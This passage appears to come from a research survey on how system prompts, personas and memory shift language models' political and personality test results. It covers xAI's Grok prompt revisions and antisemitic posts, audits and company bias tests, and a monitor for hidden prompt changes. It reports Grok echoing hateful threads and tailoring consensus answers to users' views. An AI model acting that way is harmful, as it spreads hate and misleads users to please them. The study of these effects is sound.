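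A model can also drift from its assistant character without any system prompt. In long simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that all three models stayed close to this character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or discussed whether AI is self-aware. The content of the latest user message predicted more than half of the variation in how close the models were to the assistant character. The study did not test questionnaires, but items about moods and inner life might have a similar effect. If so, an empty system prompt would not keep the model in one state throughout a test.

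### Changed relations between concepts

A persona may change what a line means as well as move the model along it, but the contrast method treats the line as fixed. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B four system prompts and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. Under each prompt, they used contrasting word pairs to build 33 lines, including one from "bad" to "good" and one from "conservative" to "liberal". They checked whether a word's position on one of these two lines predicted its position on the other.

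| System prompt | Strength of the correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0% |
| "Respond as a helpful AI assistant" | 0.21 | 4% |
| "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" | 0.75 | 56% |
| "Respond as an American conservative Republican" | 0.79 | 62% |

Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good", and the same was true of "conservative" under the conservative persona. The changes extended well beyond the names of the two sides. For instance, "collective" moved toward "strong" and "successful" under the liberal persona but had almost no relation to either under the conservative one. The differences between the two personas were similar across eight models. They also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between simple word models that the researchers had trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

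These changes also affected how the model responded to steering. When Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama along one line, such as soft to hard, its ratings of words on other lines changed too. The relations between lines under the active persona predicted these side effects better than those under the opposite persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* similarly reports that the directions for traits, including assertiveness, differ from one persona to another. A direction found in the ordinary assistant may therefore be a poor measure when the model plays another persona.

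The one-sentence political persona changed the relations among thousands of words that would not appear in a political questionnaire. The large score shifts under such personas are therefore hard to explain as separate adjustments to individual items. This doesn't mean that every behaviour changes too.

### Length, format and style

None of these experiments tested a system-prompt rule about length or format on its own. The mildest prompt was Kozlowski and colleagues' "helpful AI assistant", which had a small effect on the relation between politics and goodness. Their experiment is one of the few to directly compare a generic assistant prompt with an empty one, but it doesn't show whether questionnaire answers changed. Lu and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they combined answers given with no system prompt and answers given with prompts such as "Respond as yourself" into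 one average for the assistant.

In the study's conversations, requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, tended to move models away from the assistant persona, while requests for a checklist or a more concrete draft tended to keep them in it. An ordinary instruction about style might therefore change a model's general state more than one about format. These requests were user messages in the middle of conversations, so the topic and earlier turns may also have contributed.

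Length and political slant are also somewhat connected inside the models that Kim and colleagues tested. Steering the models toward the liberal end made their texts on gun control and climate change longer. If a word limit worked by reversing that connection, it would make answers more conservative. But in the Washington Post's test, more answers argued only for the left under the word limit.

These measurements require access to a model's activations, so researchers outside the companies can't run them on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. They could put the Post's five sentences into the system prompt of an open-weight model, ask the same 30 questions and record how far each sentence shifts the model's activations along a political direction before it starts to write. If the word limit caused no shift but still produced one-sided answers, lack of space would be the more likely cause. If it shifted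 the activations to the left, the researchers could cancel the shift, keep the word limit and see whether the right's arguments came back.

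## Chat products with their own system prompts

People outside an AI company often can't read the system prompt of its chat product, so they can only compare changes in its answers with whatever the company discloses. Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, is unusually well suited to this comparison because xAI has published many of Grok's prompts and revised them often, sometimes after public complaints from its owner, Elon Musk.

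### Grok in July 2025

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after an incident in May 2025, when Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out that xAI never released the changed text.

In early July, xAI revised the published prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another new sentence instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Also on 8 July, Grok's account on X published a series of antisemitic posts that praised Adolf Hitler, called Grok "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and removed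 the sentence about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt.

In an explanation posted on 12 July, xAI blamed different text. According to the company, an update to the bot's code had mistakenly restored some old instructions for about 16 hours, but the language model had not changed. xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations, removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour went away. The three lines it named told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct; to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply; and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its other values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

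Two of the three lines are ordinary instructions about style. They would probably be harmless in a thread about football, but in a thread of antisemitic posts, an instruction to reflect the tone is close to an instruction to be antisemitic. A researcher who tested these lines with a standard political questionnaire might therefore have found little wrong.

xAI's account is plausible, but it is the company's own, and xAI did not publish the results of its ablations. Nobody outside the company could repeat them on the system as it was, because the bot's replies also depended on the posts it read and on code that only xAI could see. If the account is right, the published prompt was not a complete record of what the bot received that day. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, so anyone comparing Grok's answers from the beginning and end of the month may be comparing two models as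 well as two prompts.

Kröger and Barkett reproduce the published prompt for Grok 4, which contains both of the disputed July sentences. It also tells Grok to look for sources that represent all sides of a controversy. If a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan answer, the prompt allows Grok to ignore the restriction and give a non-partisan view. The forced-choice format of the Political Compass Test fits this description well, so Grok might ignore the format in the app but follow it through an API without that prompt. The prompt also tells Grok to answer questions about its own identity and preferences from what it already knows and to distrust outside sources, which could affect a personality test.

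### Old prompts on one API

The New York Times tried to reconstruct the effect of xAI's revisions to Grok's system prompt. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions of the chatbot by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

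According to figures quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mostly those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A survey with more questions on discrimination and fewer on the economy could therefore have shown the same prompts moving Grok to the left overall.

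When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (WBUR, 2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* adds that later changes to the prompt brought Grok's answers closer to neutral again.

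The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses, and its answers were more neutral. The Decoder takes this as a sign that the public version's bias came from deliberate editing for X's audience. The difference does suggest that the prompt contributed to the bias, but the answers that moved left are harder to explain as deliberate because they went against Musk's stated wishes. They may be side effects of instructions that xAI wrote for another purpose.

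Swapping system prompts through an API changes little besides the prompt, provided that the model behind the API stays the same. But Grok on X reads posts and searches the web before it answers, so an instruction to distrust the media can affect which sources it uses as well as how it words an answer. An API test without the same search tools would miss the effect on sources.

### The same script on two versions of Grok

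In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) sent the same scripted conversations to two versions of the model, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, which is roughly the opposite of what the Times did. Timoneda used the API for both and describes the input at each turn as the conversation so far, which suggests that the Grok app's own prompt was not included.

In each conversation, a scripted user said the coming election had made them think about abortion, then gave their views over several messages. The five kinds of user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each kind of user had 50 conversations with each version, which gave 150 answers at three per conversation. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0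 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that only laid out both sides counted as a refusal.

| User | Grok 3 took a position | Average score | Grok 4.3 took a position | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
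| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

Grok 3 took a position 26% of the time when answering liberal users and 7% when answering conservative users. Grok 4.3 did so at similar rates, 22% for liberal users and 25% for conservative users, but the positions it took were less balanced. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with both sides, giving strongly liberal users a 9.2 and moderately conservative users a 1.9. Grok 4.3 still gave strongly conservative users an answer close to their own view, but it gave strongly liberal users one slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint.

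Among the answers that took a position, the average fell from 5.7 to 3.6 between the two versions. An ordinary bias score that counts refusals as 5 would have hidden most of this shift, because the averages become 5.10 and 4.72 and both versions look centrist.

The table is based on few answers. Grok 3 took a position in 100 answers and Grok 4.3 in 150, with up to three per conversation, and Grok 3's score of 0.0 for strongly conservative users is the average of only two answers. The July conversations followed a plan that Timoneda had registered in advance, but the February ones came from an archive. Grok 3 is no longer available through the API, so nobody can collect more of its answers. Timoneda notes that the change fits Musk's public statements, though outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training.

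Grok 4.3 also adapted its answers on questions with a scientific consensus. On a scale where 10 means agreement that climate change is serious and caused by humans, it scored 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. The five other models Timoneda tested all scored at least 9.4 for strong sceptics, although Google's Gemma refused to answer them about half the time.

After discussing abortion, the scripted users asked whether people should have free access to guns, which they had not mentioned before. Among answers that took a position, Grok gave a bare "Yes" in 16 of 46 to strongly anti-abortion users and in none of 119 to users who favoured legal abortion. This count is more reliable than the scores from the two AI judges, because GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as full support for free access and Claude Opus 4.8 scored it at the midpoint. The test also made a difference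 between the groups easier to find, because the users had just asked Grok to guess their ideology.

### Custom instructions and memory in ChatGPT

Chat products can carry this kind of inference from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every chat, and ChatGPT can save notes about a user to its memory. Both give the model information about the user before the first message of a new chat.

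Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested both features on GPT-4o. Without naming a party, they described one user who put gun rights ahead of gun control, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity programmes and worried about vaccination, and another user with the opposite views. They then asked eight questions in fresh chats, such as what the three biggest problems in the world are, and compared the answers with those from an account without this information.

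When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT told the user whose custom instructions held Republican views to finish the physical barriers at the border and admit immigrants on merit. It told the user with Democratic views to invest in clean energy and register voters automatically. None of the four opinions in the instructions concerned immigration, energy or voting, so ChatGPT had apparently inferred a broader political outlook from them. When the Republican views were in memory instead, the advice was milder and stressed civic education and local businesses. But the recent news stories ChatGPT chose had no clear relation to the user's politics, and its answers on the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone.

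Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers had in common, using Jaccard similarity. For two answers with sets of words $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two answers each contain 100 different words and share 40 of them, they contain 160 different words in total, and the similarity is 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25.

| Answers compared with the neutral account | Custom instructions | Memory |
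|---|---|---|
| Democratic views | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Republican views | 0.26 | 0.25 |

They take the greater similarity between the Democratic and neutral answers as support for the finding that ChatGPT leans left, but the word counts are weak evidence for that. For each feature, the Democratic answers were closer to the neutral ones on only five of the eight questions, and coin flips would produce at least five out of eight 36% of the time. The two Republican versions also resembled each other less (0.23) than either resembled the neutral answers, so the measure hardly reflects political content. The border barriers are better evidence that the stored opinions mattered, even though they come from single answers.

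ChatGPT stored the Democratic account's opinions in memory more readily than the Republican account's. It stored nothing when the researchers only repeated the statements, so they began discussing them. For the Democratic account, ChatGPT stored the view on abortion after eight messages, then stored the views on diversity programmes and guns at the first mention. For the Republican account, it stored no opinion after 11 messages about gun rights, 20 against diversity programmes and 10 about vaccination. It responded to the last two with counterarguments until the researchers told it outright to remember both views. The difference could be chance, since there was only one account per side and the conversations differed. If it holds generally, ChatGPT's memory would adapt more readily to left-wing users than to right-wing ones.

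### How OpenAI and Anthropic test themselves

The companies run their own political tests, and the role of the system prompt in them varies. OpenAI built its evaluation of October 2025 from about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

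- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI tested only its own models. It describes the evaluation as one of ChatGPT's responses but doesn't say which system prompt, if any, came before the questions.

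In OpenAI's test, charged liberal questions pulled the answers furthest from objectivity. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shift further for a conservative asker than for a progressive one. Both results can hold for a model that starts on the left. Its larger shift towards a conservative asker can end near the centre, while its smaller shift towards a progressive asker leads away from the centre and so would score worse on OpenAI's test.

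OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses show signs of political bias. This measurement has the advantage of including whatever prompts, memories and custom instructions the product used. But it is hard to compare with scores from political tests, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

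A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models from five companies. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair taking opposing sides of the same topic. For example, one might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health policy and the other for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well, and the even-handedness score was the share of pairs that passed.

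| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude.ai's | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude.ai's | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

Anthropic disclosed that it tested Claude with the Claude.ai system prompt and GPT-5 with no system prompt. The Claude.ai prompt included instructions to be even-handed, written to the same standard that the test measures. Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness but doesn't say by how many points. GPT-5 scored five or six points below the Claude models, and that gap could come from the models, the prompts or both. Testing Claude without its prompt would have helped to separate the two effects. Gemini scored 97% without a system prompt, so a model can do well on this test without one.

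Anthropic said it included system prompts where they were publicly available. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it means Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with a company's prompt and GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The models' reasoning settings also differed. Anthropic notes that developers who use Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own views, so Claude's scores of 94% and 95% don't necessarily apply to their applications.

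When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same pairs of replies for even-handedness, they agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% between human judges in a similar test. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a check on 250 prompts, reports that the two judges' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked, such as a reply that only called the issue complex, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether the judge counts an evasive answer to one side as bias.

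A model can score high on this test and still have a political lean, because it can write equally good essays for both sides but favour one when a user asks what it thinks. Anthropic included some opinion questions, but they were only one of several types of request. This may be why Grok 4 scored 96% with its own prompt a few months after xAI's revisions had moved many of Grok's answers on the Times's questions.

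Each question in the two companies' main tests stands alone, so neither test covers what happens after a user has talked about their politics for a while. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, and its average score ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Both models are newer than the ones the companies tested, and the conversations apparently didn't include the product prompts. Repeating the Claude conversations with the Claude.ai prompt would be useful because its instructions on balance might remove the difference between users.

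### Detecting a change in a hidden prompt

Testers can repeat an experiment if the product's system prompt is published, but many companies don't publish theirs. Kröger and Barkett propose monitoring a product's answers for signs that its prompt has changed. They adapted a statistical test that Levin and colleagues developed to detect whether someone was using a copy of a proprietary prompt.

The monitor asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions several times, then asks them again later. Another program converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The monitor averages the embeddings from the earlier batch to get $\mu_1$ and those from the later batch to get $\mu_2$, and computes the cosine similarity between the two averages:

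$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

If the embeddings had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. That number alone doesn't show that the chatbot has changed, because its answers vary even when nothing has changed. The monitor therefore pools the earlier and later answers to each question, randomly splits them into two new batches, and recalculates the similarity, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose similarity is no higher than the real one. If 2 splits in 1,000 gave 0.96 or less, the p-value would be 0.002, and the monitor would report a change.

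Asking several questions makes the test much more sensitive. With two earlier and two later answers to one question, there are only six ways to split the four answers into an "earlier" and a "later" batch. Swapping the two batches doesn't change their similarity, so the p-value can't fall below 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. With five questions, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 ways to split the answers, and the p-value can fall to about 0.0003.

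Kröger and Barkett tested the method on pairs of prompts, including some identical pairs to see how often it raised a false alarm. In one experiment, the changed prompt gave the model a religious outlook. In another, it made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory and told it to let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions in that second experiment were about general political matters, such as economic inequality. The first two rows combine results for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

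| Change to the system prompt | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Sympathy for a conspiracy theory | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's published prompt, rewritten | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The perfect result on Grok 4 comes from a single altered prompt, which Kröger and Barkett wrote themselves, so the 37 detections are repeated detections of the same change. The change was also blatant. They added an instruction to prefer answers in line with traditional values and Judeo-Christian ethics, and inserted similar phrases into several other instructions. One of the five test questions was about prayer in schools. The trial shows that the method can work with a long, realistic prompt, but not that it would have caught xAI's own revisions of July 2025.

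This trial used the unaltered Grok 4 prompt as the neutral version, even though it contained the sentences about biased media and politically incorrect claims. That doesn't affect the test, which detects changes rather than measuring political lean. But a monitor that started after a company had slanted its prompt would use the slanted answers as its baseline and raise an alarm when the company corrected them.

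The method may also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable change. The method would probably also flag shorter answers or more bullet points, and it could flag a new model or a different search tool. Answers to questions that depend on the news would change from month to month even if the product stayed the same.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At the threshold of 0.05 that Kröger and Barkett used, a monitor that made one independent comparison a week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Lowering the threshold to about 0.001 would reduce that chance to 5%, but the monitor would then need more answers to detect a small change.

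An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely at a product. An auditor could have people or models rate the political slant of the two batches to see whether the answers had moved left or right, or merely become shorter. If the company publishes its prompts, the auditor could also run the old and new versions on a single model through the API, as the Times did with Grok. If the API answers changed in the same way as the product's, the published revision probably caused the change. Otherwise, the cause was more likely the model, its search results or unpublished instructions, such as the old lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

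## What published studies report about their prompts

Nobody seems to have counted how many published scores for language models come from tests with an unreported system prompt, though reviewers have counted related things, such as how many studies force the model to pick an answer. The closest count is in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found twelve articles that had used the Political Compass Test on a language model. They recorded each article's models, results, prompt wording, generation settings and robustness tests, but had no category for system prompts. Their notes still give a partial answer, because half of the articles relied on prompts typed into a chat product, where the company chose the system prompt.

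### Twelve articles, ten sets of results

Röttger and colleagues searched Google Scholar and two other collections in February 2024 and found twelve articles. Ten used forced choice, and eight did not report generation settings such as temperature. Only three went beyond repeating the same prompt and tested whether the results held when the prompt or questionnaire was changed. All twelve tested a version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, and only five also tested other models.

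Two of the articles, a student thesis by van den Broek and a think-tank report by Rozado, took their Political Compass results from an earlier paper by Rozado. That leaves ten separate sets of results. Rozado produced two of them, in 2023 and 2024. The others came from España-Bonet, from Fujimoto and Takemoto, and from teams led by Hartmann, Rutinowski, Feng, Motoki, Ghafouri and Thapa. The table gives GPT-3.5's approximate position in each, first on the economic axis, where negative means left, and then on the social axis, where negative means libertarian.

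| Study | Access, where noted | Changes tested | GPT-3.5's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, January 2023 | ChatGPT, by hand | Order, formality, negation, Spanish | (−7, −5) |
| Rozado, February 2023 | ChatGPT, by hand | None | (−5, −5) |
| Rutinowski, April 2023 | ChatGPT, by hand | None (ten repeats) | (−6, −6) |
| Feng, July 2023 | – | Six paraphrases each of prompts and statements | (0, −4) |
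| Motoki, August 2023 | – | 100 random question orders | (−4, −4) |
| Fujimoto and Takemoto, October 2023 | – | None (20 repeats) | (−3, −5) |
| Ghafouri, October 2023 | – | None | (−5, −5) |
| España-Bonet, December 2023 | ChatGPT and Google's Bard, by hand | None | Declined to answer |
| Thapa, December 2023 | – | None | (2, 3), in Bangla |
| Rozado, February 2024 | – | 18 openings and 28 endings, mixed at random | (−5, −6) |

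A blank in the access column means only that Röttger and colleagues did not record this information. They also had no category for system prompts, so some of these studies may have mentioned one.

Some studies also reported their ordinary prompts incompletely. Rutinowski's team and van den Broek did not give the exact wording of their forced-choice instructions. Röttger and colleagues had to get España-Bonet's prompt and settings from the author.

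Motoki's team published their wording, so readers can judge how it might have affected the answers. They asked GPT-3.5 to list, for each statement, its own choice, the choice of an average Democrat and the choice of an average Republican. A model that has to name both parties' answers next to its own may choose differently from one that is given only the statement.

In his 2024 study, Rozado drew the opening and ending of each prompt at random. This keeps any single phrase from determining a model's score, but showing how much the phrases matter would require comparing the results by phrase. He also sent each question up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked an answer at random if it never did. Random answers average out to the centre of the compass, so a model that refused often would have looked more moderate.

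### Counts in broader reviews

A 2025 review by Ye and colleagues covers the psychological testing of language models as a whole, but its sections on methods and validation include no count of system prompts. Ye and colleagues write that most studies report and control settings such as temperature, but they give no number. By contrast, two thirds of the Political Compass articles omitted those settings. Ye and colleagues also cite Löhn and colleagues' review of 25 studies, which found that researchers often overlooked basic requirements for a valid test, such as reliability and transparency.

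Software engineering has better figures on prompt reporting. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92.31% of the papers it examined named the model and 69.58% printed the prompts word for word. Only 44.06% described different versions of a prompt and compared their results, and 23.43% discussed prompting as a threat to the validity of their findings. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 286 papers. Some papers that printed their prompts may have left out the system prompt, so the share that reported everything the model received could be lower than 69.58%.

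Some recent work is more explicit about its prompts. The next table covers a small, chosen sample of ten studies and tests from earlier sections. Most of these researchers were already interested in prompts, so they probably reported them more carefully than usual.

| Study or test | System prompt | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | None, stated | Ten phrasings and several forced-choice instructions |
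| Plisiecki and colleagues | None, stated | Three user-message prompts |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | None, stated | Six conditions describing the asker |
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | Empty, or one quoted sentence | Both compared |
| *The Personality Illusion* | Three defaults, described | Results pooled |
| Bućan and colleagues | Published | Twelve personas and a baseline |
| Washington Post | Published | None |
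| Anthropic's even-handedness test | Identified for each model | No comparison published |
| OpenAI's bias evaluation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Timoneda | Not stated directly | Five kinds of user |

Eight of the ten studies disclose their system prompt or report that they used none. Only two publish results that compare system prompts, even counting Bućan and colleagues' political personas. Disclosure is useful even without such a comparison. The Washington Post tested no alternatives, but because it published the five sentences it used, a critic could remove them and measure the difference.

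A label such as "baseline" can also mislead. Bućan and colleagues' baseline has no persona but does have a system prompt, which they release along with the twelve personas. It therefore differs from the "no system prompt" condition in Törnberg and Schimmel's study.

### How a prompt gets in without the researcher knowing

The software that prepares text for a model can add a system prompt automatically. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually come with a chat template, a short piece of code that joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies into the single text that the model reads. A template can contain a default system prompt, which it adds when the caller supplies none. The template for Alibaba's instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 models of 2024, for example, adds a line that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba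 Cloud.

Two researchers who give Qwen 2.5 the Big Five Inventory might both write "we used no system prompt" after running different tests. One sends the questionnaire without a system message, so the chat template adds a default one and the model is tested with a generic assistant prompt. The other sends an empty system message, which stops the template from adding the default.

Several studies in earlier sections used Qwen 2.5, including those by Bernardelle and colleagues and by Libovický. Whether the default line was present in any of their runs depends on their code. A researcher can check by printing the final prompt once, just before it is passed to the model, and can publish it with the results.

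Closed models are harder to check because the company prepares the text on its own servers. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), a study of political and economic bias, notes that "system prompt" there means the text that whoever hosts the model can configure, not any internal prompt set by the model's developer. Most uses of the term in published work probably need the same qualification. When researchers who used an API report using no system prompt, they can confirm only that they did not send one themselves.

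When researchers test a chat product, the conditions depend on the date and sometimes on the user. A researcher who typed the Political Compass Test into ChatGPT in early 2023 got whatever system prompt OpenAI was using that day. If the article gives no date of access, readers cannot match the answers to a version of the product, even if OpenAI later publishes its old prompts. The sampling settings are hidden too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) notes that people widely assume ChatGPT has a default temperature of 0.7, though OpenAI has not disclosed the details. DeepSeek lists a default of 1.0 for its API but none for its app.

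A model can behave very differently through the API than in the consumer product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scored eight positive and negative behaviours in conversations with the same nominal models through the API and in the ChatGPT interface. GPT-4o's negative behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the interface. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the interface, but the gap was smaller. The system prompt, safety filters, memory and a different model version could all have contributed, and none of the eight behaviours was a political or personality score. Still, the results show that an article may leave out something important if it reports only "GPT-4o" and not how the model was accessed.

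It is often impossible to reconstruct a study's conditions afterwards. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that by 17 August 2026, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available from the service it had used. One of the ten, Gemma 3 12B, has public parameters and could still be run elsewhere. But when a company has withdrawn a closed model, an unreported prompt cannot be recovered. The study's detailed records did make it possible to re-examine seven of its own claims and assumptions without collecting new data, and only one remained strongly supported.

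*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of how models answer people asking for relationship advice, is an example of fuller reporting. It states that each model received only the text of the person's post, without instructions or a persona. It also gives the temperature, the maximum length of answers, the access dates of 20 to 25 January 2026, the intermediary service (OpenRouter) and the exact identifier of each model. Because the paper prints both names and identifiers, readers can see that the model it calls "DeepSeek v3.2" has the identifier "deepseek-chat-v3-0324", which looks like an earlier release.

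### Four kinds of claim

An unknown prompt doesn't damage all published findings equally. One can write the score $S$ of model $m$ under prompt $p$ as

$$S_{m,p} = a_m + b_p + c_{m,p}$$

Here $a_m$ is model $m$'s average score over some set of prompts, $b_p$ is the shift that prompt $p$ causes in all models, and $c_{m,p}$ is any further shift specific to that model with that prompt. A single published score from one unreported prompt is the sum of these terms, and readers can't tell how much of it is $a_m$.

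Published Political Compass scores for GPT-3.5 vary too much for any one of them to be trusted as exact. Seven of the ten sets of results used forced choice and gave the model a position. Its economic score ranged from −7 to −3, with an average of −5.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Hartmann reported the −7 and Fujimoto and Takemoto the −3, both for what many readers would call ChatGPT. The tests also differed in GPT-3.5 version, date and sampling randomness, so prompts may explain only part of this spread.

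Röttger and colleagues isolated the effect of wording. They used no system prompt, always took the most probable answer, and changed only the phrase that asked for the model's opinion. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statements to (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state your opinion", a straight-line distance of about 3 points. An early version of Mistral 7B moved nearly as far.

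Shifts of that size may be less common now, since ten such phrases typically moved economic scores by only about a quarter of a point in the newer models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested. Röttger and colleagues also reported the distance between the two most extreme of their ten phrases, which is always larger than a typical difference. They took only the most probable answer, which can make scores more sensitive to wording and could have increased that distance further. An unreported phrase therefore probably leaves a current model's score uncertain by a fraction of a point, but an unreported system prompt with a word limit, a persona or another language could shift the score much more.

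**Rankings of models.** A ranking is safer if every model received the same prompt, even when nobody knows what it was. The difference between models $X$ and $Y$ under a shared prompt is

$$S_{X,p} - S_{Y,p} = (a_X - a_Y) + (c_{X,p} - c_{Y,p})$$

If $X$ and $Y$ both run with prompt $p$, the common shift $b_p$ cancels out, and only the model-specific shifts can change their order. If $X$ runs with prompt $p$ and $Y$ with prompt $q$, the difference between them also includes $b_p - b_q$. Suppose $X$ averages −5 and $Y$ averages −4, and $X$'s product prompt moves any model 1.5 points to the right while $Y$'s has no effect. A tester who uses the two products would get −3.5 for $X$ and −4 for $Y$, and would report that $Y$ is further left.

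Röttger and colleagues' figures show how a difference in prompts can reverse a comparison between models. When they asked Mistral and GPT-3.5 how they "perceive" the statements, Mistral scored −3.5 on the social axis and GPT-3.5 scored −1.9, so Mistral was the more libertarian. With "state your opinion", GPT-3.5 scored −4.4. If one research team had tested Mistral with the first wording and another had tested GPT-3.5 with the second, GPT-3.5 would have appeared more libertarian. A reader combining their articles could not detect the reversal if the prompts were not printed.

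Reporting the prompts helps readers interpret a comparison even when the models were given different ones. Anthropic reported which prompts it used in its even-handedness test, so readers can tell that Claude's lead over GPT-5 might come from the prompts.

Long rankings are especially sensitive to model-specific shifts because neighbouring models have such similar scores. Bućan and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Peng and colleagues, with 43 models from 19 families, as the largest so far. If 43 models were spread evenly over 6 points of an axis, neighbours would be only 0.14 points apart (6 ÷ 42). A shift of half a point in one model's score could move it three or four places.

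Claims about which **side of the centre** a model is on are the most robust of the four kinds, because a prompt can reverse them only if its effect is larger than the model's distance from the centre. All seven forced-choice results placed GPT-3.5 on the libertarian left. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten phrasings, and both stayed in that quadrant every time. Hartmann's team found GPT-3.5 substantially more centrist on a negated version of the test, but in the same quadrant.

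The exceptions in the table involved larger changes. Feng's team let the model respond in its own words and used a second program to decide whether it had agreed, and GPT-3.5 scored about zero on the economic axis. Thapa's team used the same method in Bangla and got a right-wing, authoritarian score. So an unknown prompt can undermine even this claim if it might have changed the language or format of the answers.

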